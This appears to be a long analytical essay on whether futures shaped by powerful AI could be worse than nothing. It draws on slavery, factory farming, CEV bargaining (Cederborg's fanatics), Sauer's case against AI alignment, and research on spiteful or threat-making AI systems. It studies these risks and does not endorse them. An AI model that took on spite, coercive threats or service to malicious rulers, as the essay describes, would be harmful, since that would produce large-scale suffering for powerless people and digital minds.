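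The agreement benefits its participants only if at least five billion people take part. Forethought thinks people might value personal projects only a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared good, in which case far fewer would be enough. Everyone would still prefer to let others contribute, and Forethought expects governments with the power to tax to handle this better than voluntary contracts.

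If an unfair aggregation disfavours a small minority and the rest can cooperate, slight goodwill could help the victims a great deal, whereas a single ruler with the same feelings would give them nothing. The gain from cooperation also depends on the form of the utility function. If people spend a fixed fraction of their money on shared goals regardless of price, cooperation makes no difference.

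Cooperation amplifies whatever people have in common, which in the earlier model was hostility. Forethought recognises that people might jointly fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers, but it doesn't expect this to be the main effect, because most people's values are not directly opposed.

### Trade, and the danger of threats

Goodwill would be less necessary if everyone came to value the same things, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this will happen. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. If there are objective moral truths, people might learn them and not be motivated to act on them.

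They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, and a few want as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Similarly, if most people don't care about digital minds but could treat them well without giving up much, the few who do care could pay the majority to do so. This is the decisive-minority argument with payments in place of votes, and it fails in the same way when power is so concentrated that nobody who cares has anything to trade.

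Bargaining also makes threats possible. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. This is a particular problem for a view that relies on goodwill, because Alice can gain from the threat only if Bob cares about the animals.

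Even a few carried-out threats could outweigh a great deal of good if suffering takes few resources to produce or counts for more than happiness. The same could happen if value has limits. Suppose the good in a future can add at most 100, the bad can subtract at most 100, and the two are counted separately. A vast enough future could reach both limits and have a total value of zero. If only the good had a limit, the total could fall far below zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in depth, but conclude that threats could make some of these futures "worse than extinction".

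This is a substantial concession, though it doesn't make them pessimists overall. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5% to 10%, which is still much better than nothing because the potential value is enormous.

### If other people's values are worth little

All these arguments assume that the favoured people's lives contain a great deal of good. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a line of thought that casts doubt on this. It starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by almost the right values could be worthless if those values lacked one important thing. For example, people who had lost the capacity for boredom might spend eternity replaying a single perfect experience.

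The reasoning behind this is statistical. Two sets of values can agree closely across all the situations people normally meet, but may disagree across the much larger range of possibilities that a powerful optimiser searches. The outcome that scores highest on one set of values might then be no better than a random one on the other. Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of town and then head for opposite ends of the map.

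Yudkowsky worries about this mainly in AI, but Carlsmith asks why it wouldn't apply to people too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily endorse the endlessly repeated experience that Yudkowsky thinks worthless. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians (who care only about reducing suffering) have a lot in common, but with unlimited power the first would pursue bliss and the second nothingness.

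Someone who considers other people's idealised values nearly worthless will see little good to offset any suffering. If she thinks the 90 favoured lives contain only 1% of the value that the people living them see in them, she counts each life as 0.1 instead of 10, for a total of 9. The ten neglected people, at −1 each, bring the total down to −1, so she considers this mildly unfair future slightly worse than an empty one.

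The same applies to resources. Suppose the favoured get a thousandth of the value she thinks they could get from each unit. If a unit spent on suffering does as much harm as the best use of a unit does good, spending about 0.1% of resources on suffering would cancel out the good done by the rest. If it does 100 times as much harm, about one unit in 100,000 would be enough. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the view, because people's ideas of a perfect life differ far more than their ideas of agony do. Disagreement could therefore reduce the good she sees in the future without reducing the harm.

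Carlsmith doesn't endorse the extreme conclusion. He notes that the argument about optimisation is far from conclusive. He also notes that if tiny differences destroyed all value, a person couldn't trust even herself after reading a book or falling in love. He thinks plenty of people, given complete power, would do much better than fill the universe with paperclips, and would make the future what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place To Live".

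People can also think that a life goes well for the person living it without admiring what that person does with it. Somebody might find Ann's ten thousand monuments to herself ridiculous and still agree that Ann is having a wonderful time. The person-by-person argument requires only agreement about how well Ann's life goes for her, so Carlsmith's worry undermines it only if people disagree about welfare itself, as when they disagree about whether an endlessly repeated experience is bliss or not worth having at all.

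### What has to be true

The view is right only if hostility towards the disfavoured is weak and the aggregation counts some goodwill towards them. As in the worked model, a few protectors can outweigh a lot of faint dislike, but not if the rule ignores them or the planners never included them. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about power, arguing that goodness doesn't have to rule the world but needs enough strength to protect itself.

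The victims must also be few relative to the people who benefit, which could be hard to achieve in a rich future. A wealthy society with some goodwill may well be able to look after ten forgotten people. But if minds become cheap to create, the neglected might be programs that can suffer and that people forgot to switch off, and they could outnumber the favoured by far more than ten to one.

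## The view that exploitation and domination are enough to make it worse than nothing

Forgotten programs would outnumber everybody else only by an odd accident, but owners would deliberately create useful programs in whatever numbers were profitable. People who think exploitation could make the future worse than nothing have something like this in mind, and their view doesn't require anyone to wish harm. In the worked model, 50 victims at −20 each were enough to push the total below zero, even though the favoured were indifferent to them. Whether the view is right depends on how many victims a real future would contain and how bad their lives would be.

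### The "selfish bastards" problem

Yudkowsky's majority who would happily own artificial people come from what he calls the "selfish bastards" problem. In it, Fred is paying Grace to build a machine that will carry out everyone's extrapolated volition, and Evelyn has decided not to oppose them. They worry that 90% of humanity would still choose to own and hurt artificial people after all the learning and reflection the machine can simulate. Yudkowsky stipulates that the extrapolation works properly and that the 90% gain enough from being God-Emperors to outweigh a determined minority.

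Suppose that 100 people each have a life worth +10, and that 90 of them would each gain another 5 from owning three slaves. Each slave has a life worth −10. The remaining ten people are appalled, and each would give up 20 units to prevent it. Under the rule, the gain of 450 outweighs the objection of 200, so the slavery is allowed. If disapproval doesn't lower the objectors' own welfare, the 100 people now have 1,450 units of welfare. The 270 slaves have −2,700, so the total is −1,250.

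Nobody in this example has a hostile preference. The owners would be just as pleased with slaves who felt fine, provided they cost no more. The objectors' concern even gives each slave a positive effective weight of about 0.07. But that weight would have to be about 0.17 before the rule rejected slavery, so the objectors would need to care more than twice as much as they do.

The procedure is perfectly fair to the hundred people. They all have the same weight, and the ten lose only because the others have more at stake in total. This fairness doesn't help the slaves, since they exist only because of the decision and have no say in it.

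Yudkowsky considers the usual reasons for sharing control with the other 90% and finds that none of them holds in this example. Fairness to the majority must be weighed against fairness to the artificial people they would hurt. The project doesn't need the majority's support, because they weren't giving any. Evelyn, Fred and Grace also can't defer to the result as wiser than their own judgement, because it is worse by their own standards, even after reflection.

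To fix this, Yudkowsky suggested letting the project's contributors vote on the first result, with votes weighted by how much each person contributed. They could reject it only if their extrapolated volition judged it too horrible to allow in some non-relative sense, not merely because they preferred the fallback. (This is close to asking whether it would be worse than nothing, though Yudkowsky doesn't define the standard that way.) The fallback leaves out whatever in people would ignore others' welfare. If the contributors rejected that too, the machine would shut down safely.

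This would help the artificial people only if the contributors cared about them. It would also matter whom the machine counts as "others". A filter for people who would mistreat other humans wouldn't exclude someone who is considerate towards every human but thinks of an artificial mind as a household appliance.

Including the victims' values in the aggregation may just create different victims. Yudkowsky, explaining why he would leave animals out, imagines that their extrapolated volitions outvote ours and choose a world where the animals now alive become God-Emperors and rule over other, suffering animals. This strange example illustrates a general problem. Any group that can create new minds can create minds that it didn't count, and extending the vote to everybody who exists today doesn't protect them.

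### What slavery shows about replaceable workers

Yudkowsky's 90% is hypothetical. We have to look at history for evidence of how people treat others whom they own and regard mainly as useful.

SlaveVoyages, a database historians compiled from voyage records, estimates that traders put about 12.5 million Africans on ships to the Americas, and that about 10.7 million survived the crossing. Roughly a million landed in Jamaica, but the island had only about 311,000 enslaved people when Britain's abolition of slavery took effect in 1834. Traders had shipped some arrivals on to other colonies, and a small number of people had gained their freedom. But deaths had also exceeded births for most of the period, and planters had bought replacements.

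Mainland North America received fewer than 400,000 captives directly from Africa, yet the United States census of 1860 counted almost four million enslaved people. The owners there needn't have been any kinder than those in the sugar colonies, where the work was deadlier than growing tobacco and tropical diseases killed many people. A planter with a steady supply of captives could also find it cheaper to buy an adult than to let a pregnant woman rest and then feed her child until the child was old enough to work.

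This qualifies the idea, mentioned in connection with Wright's settlers, that exploiters have a reason to keep their workers alive. They need a workforce, but they may not need any particular worker for long, so how well their self-interest protects her depends on the cost of replacing her. Even a higher cost may not protect her enough. Workers became harder to replace after Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, but the enslaved population of Jamaica still fell by about a tenth between 1817 and 1834.

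Much of this suffering was a by-product, in that a planter who whipped people to make them cut cane faster would have lost nothing if they had cut it just as fast without whipping. But the motives were mixed. The diary of Thomas Thistlewood, an overseer in eighteenth-century Jamaica, records punishments he devised to disgust and humiliate people, as well as his constant sexual abuse of enslaved women. It is hard to explain all of this as a way to increase sugar production. Slavery is therefore good evidence of what exploitation and domination do together, but weaker evidence of what pure indifference would do.

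In the late eighteenth century, enslaved people outnumbered white people in Jamaica by about ten to one. If each white person had a life worth +10, enslaved lives averaging just −1 would have cancelled out the good. The island, considered as a world of its own, could well have been worse than an empty one. The ratio of victims to beneficiaries is much lower if we also count the millions of Europeans who had sugar in their tea, but sugar gave them only a small pleasure, and for most of them it didn't determine whether their lives were decent or miserable.

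### What animal farming shows about indifference

Animal farming is a purer case of suffering as a by-product. Hardly anyone who buys a chicken wants it to have suffered, but many people won't pay much more for one that enjoyed its life.

According to recent figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019. These numbers have grown because people became richer and production became cheaper, not because people became more hostile to chickens or fish.

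More animals die each year than are alive at once, because farmers usually kill chickens raised for meat when they are a few weeks old. More than 25 billion chickens are alive at any given time, about three for each human. If the average human life is worth +10 and we leave out every other animal, the total reaches zero when each chicken's life is worth about −3.3 over the same period. Someone who thinks that chickens feel pain roughly as people do could easily believe the total is already negative, while someone who thinks a chicken's experience matters a hundredth as much as a person's would find −3.3 absurd.

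We can learn from this case without settling that question. People who eat meat are not unusually bad, and many love their dogs. But their combined demand maintains an enormous population of animals whose welfare matters to the industry mainly when it affects costs. Laws on cages and slaughter exist because some people care, but the restraint they place on producers is modest compared with the industry's scale.

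Farming also shows why suffering of this kind might end abruptly. If somebody made identical meat without animals at a lower price, most customers would have no reason to keep buying the old kind. A society that tortured animals because it enjoyed their pain would not switch. Whether the indifference of today's meat eaters predicts a terrible future therefore depends on whether a painless substitute becomes available and whether people accept it. Some would surely insist on meat from a real animal even if they couldn't taste the difference.

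### Exploitation that leaves a life worth living

Some exploitation cannot make a future worse than an empty one. Suppose the 270 slaves in the earlier example have lives worth +2 instead of −10. They could have had much better lives, and their owners wrong them by owning them. But their lives now add 540 to the total instead of subtracting 2,700. Adding more people like them makes the exploitation more extensive and raises the total further above zero.

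Exploitation can bring the total below zero only if it leaves victims with lives that are worse than nothing overall. A woman who spends five terrible years in forced labour and forty good years in freedom may still have a life well worth living. But a mind that somebody creates for one painful task and then deletes has no good years to make up for the pain. Victims created to be exploited are therefore especially worrying, because the exploiter can create only the part of a life that is useful to him.

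It is often hard to tell whether a life contains more good than bad. Enslaved people usually struggled to stay alive, and they raised families and made music under conditions intended to leave them no time for either. Some readers will take this as evidence that their lives were worth living, though people also stay alive out of fear of death, hope of escape or love for their children, and these motives are weak evidence either way. Farmed animals' lives are even harder to judge, because the animals can't tell us how they feel, and a cow on good pasture probably has a very different life from a hen in a cage.

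The exploiter's interests don't settle it either. He wants whatever conditions get him the most for his money. If contented workers are more productive, he may give them good lives without caring about them at all. If frightened workers are more productive, he will frighten them. There is no special reason for the most profitable conditions to be just above zero or just below it. (Some philosophers think that exploitation which benefits the exploited cannot be worse than ignoring them, but that concerns how we judge the same welfare, not how to add it up.)

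### If machines can do all the work

Slavery and animal farming exist because the owners need something their victims provide. A machine intelligence powerful enough to carry out a plan for the whole future could presumably pick cotton, cook dinner and invent medicines better than any person, so nobody would have an economic reason to keep slaves.

A similar argument applies to soldiers and rebels. Past rulers needed people to fight for them and feared that those people might overthrow them, which gave them reasons for conscription, informers and purges. A ruler with an army of loyal machines could do without all of these, so even a dreadful one might find that most of the traditional cruelties no longer served a purpose.

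This objection is strong against any prediction that simply extends the history of slavery into the future. It doesn't show that the powerless would do well, since people whom nobody needs have also lost their bargaining power. If the objection succeeds, the powerful might still let them starve, or kill them for their land, but the victims would probably not suffer for long enough to make the future worse than nothing.

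In 2026 the objection came up in an argument about whether to hurry. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want somebody to launch a superintelligence. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, unless it kills everyone. Launching raises their life expectancy if

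(1 − chance of annihilation) × 1,400 > 40,

so they should accept any risk up to about 97%.

In this model, failure means death. Bostrom allows the quality of life to change after a successful launch, but he gives it a positive value in every case, so nobody can end up with a long life that is worse than none. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, including digital minds with moral status. He acknowledges these limits, and he is asking about the interests of existing people rather than the value of the whole future.

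The limits greatly affect the answer. Suppose the launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, a 40% chance of giving people 1,400 good years and a 10% chance of giving them 1,400 years in servitude. If a year of servitude is as bad as an ordinary year is good, the expected value is 560 − 140 = 420 good years, still far more than 40. If it is five times as bad, the expected value is 560 − 700 = −140, and launching is worse than immediate death for everyone. The 10% is only illustrative, and the debate under Bostrom's paper was about whether the probability should be closer to 0% or 100%.

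### Rulers who want subordinates

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter called cousin_it argued that Bostrom had overlooked a future much worse than everyone dying, one in which large numbers of people end up in servitude they can't escape. cousin_it thinks this would most likely happen if powerful people succeed in making an AI obey them, and that anyone who expects the powerful to be voluntarily kind is ignoring history.

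Another commenter replied that if machine labour leaves no work for servants, the lessons of history depend on what the rich and powerful are like. They might want to harm the poor. Or they might be mostly selfish, and glad to help when it costs next to nothing or gets their name on a building, but not when it cuts into "the yacht and caviar budget". This commenter expects the selfish kind. A future under one of today's technology executives might then be a luxurious utopia, except that he had brainwashed everyone into thanking him for their eternal life. The commenter doesn't consider this ideal, but thinks it is arguably far better than a world with death and suffering, such as our own.

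cousin_it answered that this choice left out the main motive, because the powerful want to feel socially dominant. As a child, cousin_it went to a restaurant with waiters for the first time and felt that the service was partly an ugly ritual of dominance. Kings who make their subjects say "Your Majesty" are further along the same scale. A robot might bring the soup faster, but it can't satisfy somebody who wants another person to bow while serving it. This is the preference that Smith attributed to slave owners, and better machines do nothing to weaken it.

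So the machine-labour objection works against exploitation for services but not against domination. We still need to know how badly the subordinates would fare. When the other commenter asked for details, cousin_it suggested that rulers might force people to act out a war, breed them selectively, sell them to one another, or alter their minds so that they loved serving, like the house elves in *Harry Potter*. cousin_it admitted to having no specific picture in mind, but was convinced that a world with such absolute power over people would be dark.

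These possibilities would affect the total in very different ways. People who really love serving might have excellent lives, however degrading an outsider finds them. The grateful citizens in the brainwashed utopia clearly do, while the people in the war do not. A third participant asked how far rulers would deliberately create painful conditions to enjoy the contrast with their own lives, and concluded that nobody can currently know. That is the right question to ask, because a wish for deference makes the future worse than nothing only if the deference rulers want involves enough misery, and wanting misery for its own sake is already malice.

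The numbers are more alarming for domination than in the earlier examples, because a few rulers might control everybody else, whereas the worked model had 90 favoured people and ten disfavoured. Suppose 1,000 rulers each have a life worth +10,000, a thousand times better than an ordinary good life. Their lives total +10 million, but eight billion subjects with lives at just −0.01 each total −80 million. When nearly everybody is a subject, the quality of the rulers' lives hardly matters, and the future is worse than nothing if the average subject's life is even slightly bad.

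By the same reasoning, such a future is much better than nothing if the average subject's life is even slightly good. A ruler can pay personal attention to only a limited number of courtiers, and the other subjects might be free to get on with their lives after an annual parade. Rivalry between rulers could remove this limit, because if each wants more subjects than the others, none ever has enough, and they may start to manufacture people.

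### Charity and the other small urges

The discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes the hope that even mostly selfish rulers would do some good with what they don't need, and that a few would set up "nature preserves" where the powerless live happily. cousin_it had met the idea before and asked why most of the powerless would end up in the preserves rather than under someone less pleasant, but nobody answered.

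The question is worth asking because great wealth lets people act on even a very weak wish to dominate others, just as it lets them act on weak kindness. People rich enough to give every poor person a moon could also afford a moon full of servants.

Charitable rulers could prevent or outweigh at least some of this harm. They want the powerless to live well wherever they are, so they would pay other rulers to release them. A ruler who only mildly enjoys having subjects might accept the payment, or accept convincing machines that bow but feel nothing instead of people. The charitable could also create many new happy people, so the good might outweigh the bad even if they rescued nobody. All of this depends on the charitable having enough resources and on their rivals being willing to sell. A ruler who wants real submission from real people, and who already has everything money can buy, may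 refuse any offer.

Evidence about present generosity is mixed. *Aligned AI is dual use technology* claims that spontaneous help for strangers is extremely rare, and that the median American gives nothing to fight global poverty, even among Americans with a hundred or a thousand times as much money as Nigerians have. But a median of zero is compatible with large gifts from a minority, and some billionaires do give. A few generous rulers could fill a great many nature preserves, but they could not help other rulers' subjects if every ruler had complete control over his own and nobody could interfere.

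Another participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doubts that powerful people would restrain one another on behalf of those who have no power, and asks, "How's veganism doing?" The comparison is apt, because animals depend entirely on the goodwill of people who don't need to fear them. But it slightly overstates the case, because vegans have to persuade people to give up something they enjoy, whereas rulers in a world of abundance could perhaps protect the powerless without giving up anything they would miss.

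In a separate discussion from 2026, a commenter makes the same point about charity and then ranks five futures. Powerful people with obedient AIs who "screw" most other people over come third, an AI that kills everyone comes fourth, and vast suffering comes last. So somebody can expect the urge to dominate to outweigh charity and still think the result is better than nothing. A reply ranks obedient AI much lower, on the grounds that power makes people sadistic and so obedient AI would lead to vast suffering by default. This argument depends on sadism as well as domination.

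### Machines that can suffer

If the machines that replace human workers can suffer, they are the new slaves, and there is still an economic reason for servitude. The majority Yudkowsky describes, for example, wanted artificial people.

The lesson from Jamaica applies to programs in an extreme form. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so its owner has hardly any reason to protect a particular copy. A human slave in agony eventually gets ill, runs away or dies, and the owner bears part of the loss. A program's owner could restore it every morning to its state before the previous day's work, with no memory of that work. If suffering doesn't slow the program down, the owner may never notice the suffering.

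A workforce of sentient programs could also be far larger than any human one. Suppose eight billion people with lives at +10 each use 1,000 sentient programs. If the programs averaged just −0.01, they would cancel the good in all the human lives. But if they mildly enjoyed their work, at +0.01 each, they would double the total. Making many copies multiplies the effect of whatever the typical program feels, but it gives no reason to expect misery rather than pleasure. The pessimistic case needs a separate reason to expect misery, such as Baumann's suggestion that learning works best with pain, or owners who never check how their programs feel.

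Owners with even slight goodwill might pay to check whether their programs suffer, if a painless version cost almost the same. But they would need to know what to look for, which could be much harder than being willing to help. People can tell that a whipped man is in pain, but they might not be able to judge a program by what it writes, because it could suffer while writing cheerful emails or describe agony it doesn't feel.

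One reply to Andrew Sauer's *The case against AI alignment* (2022) argues that ordinary digital computers can never combine their separate processes into a single conscious experience, so "digital minds" is an oxymoron. If so, most of the machine-labour objection stands after all. Another comment compares consciousness research to alchemy in the 1400s, which seems a fair reason not to rely on either answer. Even a small chance that the machines can suffer matters when there might be trillions of them, though so does a small chance that they can be happy.

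### Experiments and entertainment

Rulers might also want people for purposes that better robots can't serve, such as research on how human beings respond to a disease or a new form of government. A detailed simulation might replace the human subjects, but one accurate enough to show how people would suffer might have to suffer itself.

Research on its own probably wouldn't involve enough victims to make the future worse than an empty one. Katy Taylor and Laura Rego Alvarez estimated that scientists used about 192 million animals worldwide in 2015, which is less than 1% of the land animals that people kill for food each year. Repeating an experiment is also less useful once somebody knows the answer, and an intelligent machine might need fewer trials than we do. Research would be a larger danger if creating minds took so few resources that nobody bothered to limit the number of test subjects.

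Entertainment has no such limit, because people start another series when they finish one, and each viewer may want a different story. If every viewer had a private world full of characters who can feel, even peaceful people who like murder mysteries could cause a great deal of suffering. The forced war that cousin_it imagined also counts as entertainment if the rulers only want a spectacle.

Most viewers today are happy with actors who aren't really dying. This is good evidence that people can enjoy a story about suffering without wanting anyone to suffer, and it suggests that characters who feel nothing would satisfy them. Characters could still suffer through carelessness, if one that reacts convincingly turns out to feel something, or because some audiences pay extra for "real people" and may never have thought about their pain.

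### *The case against AI alignment*

Sauer draws the most drastic conclusion from worries of this kind. He accepts that an advanced AI without human values would probably kill everyone, but still thinks nobody should develop ways of giving it human values. An AI that turns people into paperclips has no reason to keep them alive and kills them quickly, whereas one that serves human wishes may have a lasting reason to keep them alive, for whatever its masters want.

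His description of what those masters want mixes several motives. He thinks almost everyone has an enemy they would love to see suffer, which is malice. He also suggests that every society has had an underclass that others kept down to enjoy their power, which is domination. And he expects whoever controls the AI to have somebody whose suffering they don't care about, which is indifference. Nearly everybody is dangerous by that last standard, because there is somebody they don't care about.

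One comment under the post argues more directly that exploitation is the danger. It says that people often do horrible things out of opportunistic selfishness, as when slave owners sexually abused the people they owned, while a much larger group looks away because it isn't affected. It concludes that an AI that leaves anybody out of consideration will harm them badly by serving those who would exploit them. "May" would be more accurate than "will", because giving people zero weight does no harm by itself, and many of the old gains from exploiting people could disappear once machines do the work.

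Several replies to Sauer question the evidence. One is that people can justify some suffering for those they consider undesirable, and a society can have an underclass, without endorsing extreme torture. The worst tortures are rare, people without much power commit most of them, and governments usually forbid them. Over the past few centuries, cruelty to children, prisoners, animals and the mentally ill has become less acceptable. According to the reply, most people will probably keep supporting laws against such cruelty, partly because they don't want to become victims themselves.

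This is a good reply to the claim that nearly everyone would choose torture if they could. It is a weaker reply to the worry about exploitation, because laws against animal cruelty became stricter while factory farming spread. People can be sincerely horrified by a man who burns a cat and still buy the cheapest chicken. Voters also have less of a selfish reason to ban torture if the victims are artificial minds, because no human expects to be in their position.

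Commenters under the post also disagreed about what it means to align an AI. One defined success as a machine that reliably steers away from hell whoever is in charge. Another objected that alignment only means serving the values of some person or group, so if that group wants a hell for bad people, or just a meat industry with real animals, the AI will provide it. On the second definition, Sauer is right that a technical solution guarantees nothing about how the powerless will fare. He still needs to show that the people in charge would probably choose something worse than nothing, and his examples of torture and vengeance suggest that he doesn't expect mere indifference to be enough.

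## The view that malice is the main danger

Suffering is the goal of torture and vengeance, the examples Sauer relies on most, but a by-product of factory farming. People who consider malice the main danger start from this difference, because a machine that serves malicious people well will look for ways to cause more suffering.

Better technology may well make exploitation unnecessary, but it makes persecution more effective. Suppose researchers found a way to cause ten times as much pain for the same money. A mine owner would ignore the discovery, because he makes his money by selling ore, but a persecutor on a fixed budget could cause ten times as much pain. In the past, torturers could do little when their prisoners fainted, went numb or died. A powerful enough machine could keep prisoners awake and alive indefinitely.

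It could also hurt people through whatever they care about. Cederborg, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), points out that unselfish people are vulnerable too. Somebody who could bear any amount of pain herself might be unable to bear what happens to her children, or to strangers.

Machine labour might help slaves by replacing them, but no substitute would help the victims of malice. A persecutor might mistake an actor pretending to suffer for a real victim, but his extrapolated volition would take into account that the actor feels fine.

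Malice could also do as much harm as exploitation with far fewer victims. A trillion sentient programs with a welfare of −0.01 each have a total welfare of −10 billion, the same as 100 million people at −100 each. This comparison illustrates how bad malice could be for each victim, but not how often malicious people would get their way or whether all of them would want unlimited suffering.

### What hostile people want

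*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in some circumstances. Sadism in this sense, like malice in general, doesn't require pleasure.

The definition is broader than ordinary usage in that respect, but also excludes a lot of behaviour that looks sadistic. People at a bullfight, for example, may simply lack sympathy for the bull and enjoy an impressive performance. Buhler mentions cases that are harder to explain without sadism, such as internet trolls who send flashing images to people with epilepsy in the hope of triggering a seizure, and criminals who torture strangers before killing them.

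Spite differs slightly from sadism. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), call an agent spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake. For example, a dying novelist wants her last book published. An enemy secretly burns the manuscript, and she dies happy, believing that it is at the printer's. This satisfies the enemy's spite, but it would not satisfy a sadist, because the novelist never suffers.

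In practice, spiteful people usually want their victims to notice. Buhler calls this mixture "spiteful sadism", as when someone eats more meat and praises it to upset a vegetarian. Pure spite could in principle produce a world full of people who have failed at everything and feel fine, which might be much better than an empty future. But most people want very badly not to be in agony, so a machine searching for their most important preferences to frustrate would soon find that one.

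Retribution means wanting people to suffer because they deserve it. Buhler counts it as a kind of sadism and Macé and colleagues count it as a kind of spite, but they all distinguish it from punishment that serves some further purpose. A judge who fines speeding drivers only to deter others would be satisfied if everyone wrongly believed the drivers had paid, but someone who wants retribution would not be.

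There is some evidence that people take revenge for reasons other than deterrence. Buhler quotes a review by Jackson and colleagues, which reports that people playing economic games take revenge even when they know they will never meet the other player again. The review also found that people deciding how severely to punish somebody pay more attention to whether the punishment fits the offence than to whether it will prevent future harm. This second finding is partly reassuring, because someone who thinks a theft deserves a month in prison has no reason to want two months, however powerful his machine is. But retribution has no such limit if the punisher thinks the offender deserves eternal punishment, and Macé and colleagues note that sinners have been condemned to eternal punishment in various belief systems.

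These motives are hard to infer from behaviour. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them. In another experiment, capuchin monkeys did this whenever the partner had more food, however the partner had got it. The paper interprets the chimpanzees' behaviour as punishment and the capuchins' as spite. But a chimpanzee that wanted the thief to suffer would have done the same as one that wanted to discourage theft, and the capuchins might just have disliked having less.

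Someone who makes a threat only to get a concession is an exploiter, like the warring side in Baumann's example, but people may not believe him. Macé and colleagues suggest that real spite can help here, because others are more likely to give in to somebody they think will fight even if he loses a lot by it. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a conflict, and one side values its opponent's losses half as much as it minds its own. That side's net loss is then only 5, and everybody who knows this has more reason to take its threats seriously. A cynical blackmailer who wanted to be believed could therefore have a reason to build a machine that sincerely hates people.

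Threats can also become crueller than they need to be. If a threat always works, nobody carries it out, so nobody suffers for having chosen something too severe. Macé and colleagues raise this concern about training AI systems together: if the systems settle on cooperating under threat of harsh punishment, the punishment is never used, so training does not discourage its harshness.

The influence of all these preferences depends on how much power their holders get. Buhler's *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* lists the relative power of sadism as one factor in s-risks, alongside the relative power of other preferences that could lead to them. The list doesn't show which is larger. Cederborg's best-known argument is that sadists could have far more influence than their numbers justify, even if an aggregation counts everybody equally.

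### Fanatics and heretics

Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) is about the version of Yudkowsky's proposal that uses Bostrom's parliament to settle disagreements. Every living person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate and then vote on what kind of machine should take over. They vote only once, because separate votes on separate questions could leave the machine preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Cederborg assumes that each delegate represents one person's wishes perfectly, so nothing that goes wrong is caused by a mistake about what people want.

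The delegates have to bargain as if a lottery among their votes would decide the result, although no lottery ever takes place. If the option with the most votes were sure to win, 51% of the delegates could ignore the other 49%. In a lottery the 49% might win, so the majority has a reason to offer them something.

Suppose a few fanatics consider everyone else a heretic. They sincerely believe that heretics deserve to suffer as much as possible, and they want the machine to inflict that suffering.

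If nobody offers the fanatics a deal, their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment. Even a handful of votes could win a lottery, so this is the best they can do for the people they represent. The heretics' delegates have to treat those votes as a small but real chance of something unimaginably bad. They can't remove that chance by voting against the punishment, only by offering the fanatics something they like better, and the fanatics want heretics to suffer. So the heretics' delegates promise to vote for a lesser punishment if the fanatics do too. The fanatics exchange a small chance of getting everything they want for a near certainty of getting a good part of it, and the whole parliament votes to punish almost everybody.

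The lesser punishment can be extremely severe, as long as the machine could devise a far worse one. In Cederborg's example, the machine creates a million billion new minds for each heretic, designed to make that heretic care about them as much as possible. It then spends a million billion years subjecting those minds to the worst treatment she can comprehend.

The maximum punishment was never going to happen, because the lottery is imaginary and the fanatics would have lost the actual vote by a wide margin. Yet the heretics accept a real punishment to escape a risk that exists only in the rules their delegates have to follow.

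The argument needs fanatics who are willing to accept less than the maximum punishment. Suppose they make up 1% of the population, the maximum punishment is worth −1,000 to each heretic, and any other result is worth +1. A heretic then values the lottery at 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so she would agree to any guaranteed punishment that she values above −9.01. But a fanatic who gained one unit of value for every unit she lost would value the same lottery at +9.01 and refuse anything milder, so no deal would be better for both sides. Cederborg assumes the fanatics would prefer a large chance of the lesser punishment to a small chance of the greatest. This seems plausible for people who think a terrible punishment already achieves most of what justice requires, but less so for those who would see anything short of the maximum as a betrayal.

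The heretics also don't have to agree to their own punishment. Suppose 2% of people are fanatics, 49% are heretics who would convert, and 49% are heretics who wouldn't. The fanatics could offer to spare the converts in exchange for their votes to punish the rest. That deal would have the support of 51%, none of whom would be punished.

Every heretic in this story has one delegate and one vote, just like every fanatic. Unlike Cara, who fared badly because the planners gave her no weight, the heretics have full weight and fare badly because of the rule that combines their wishes with everyone else's.

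### How much 1% of the population can demand

In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, with 1% of people hostile, Heaven at +1 and Hell at −100, the random-dictator baseline came to −0.01 for an ordinary person. More generally, if a fraction p of the population is hostile and Hell is r times as bad as Heaven is good, the baseline is worth

(1 − p) − p × r

to everyone else. This is negative when p is greater than 1/(1 + r). With r at 100 the threshold is 1/101, just under 1%. The table gives the value for other cases.

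| Badness of Hell (r) | 0.1% hostile | 1% hostile | 10% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.99 | +0.89 | −0.10 |
| 100 | +0.90 | −0.01 | −9.10 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | −9.01 | −99.10 |
| 10,000 | −9.00 | −99.01 | −999.10 |

Each figure is also the worst deal that ordinary people would accept. They could get a better one, depending on how well they bargain.

In Yudkowsky's example, the hostile 1% can't get anybody to agree to serious torment, because nobody would accept less than −0.01. If they take everything, hurt no one and live well themselves, the result is very unfair but still better than an empty future. For the future to be far worse than an empty one, as in Cederborg's story, the hostile group would have to be larger or have a much worse Hell in mind, which makes the ratio r extremely important.

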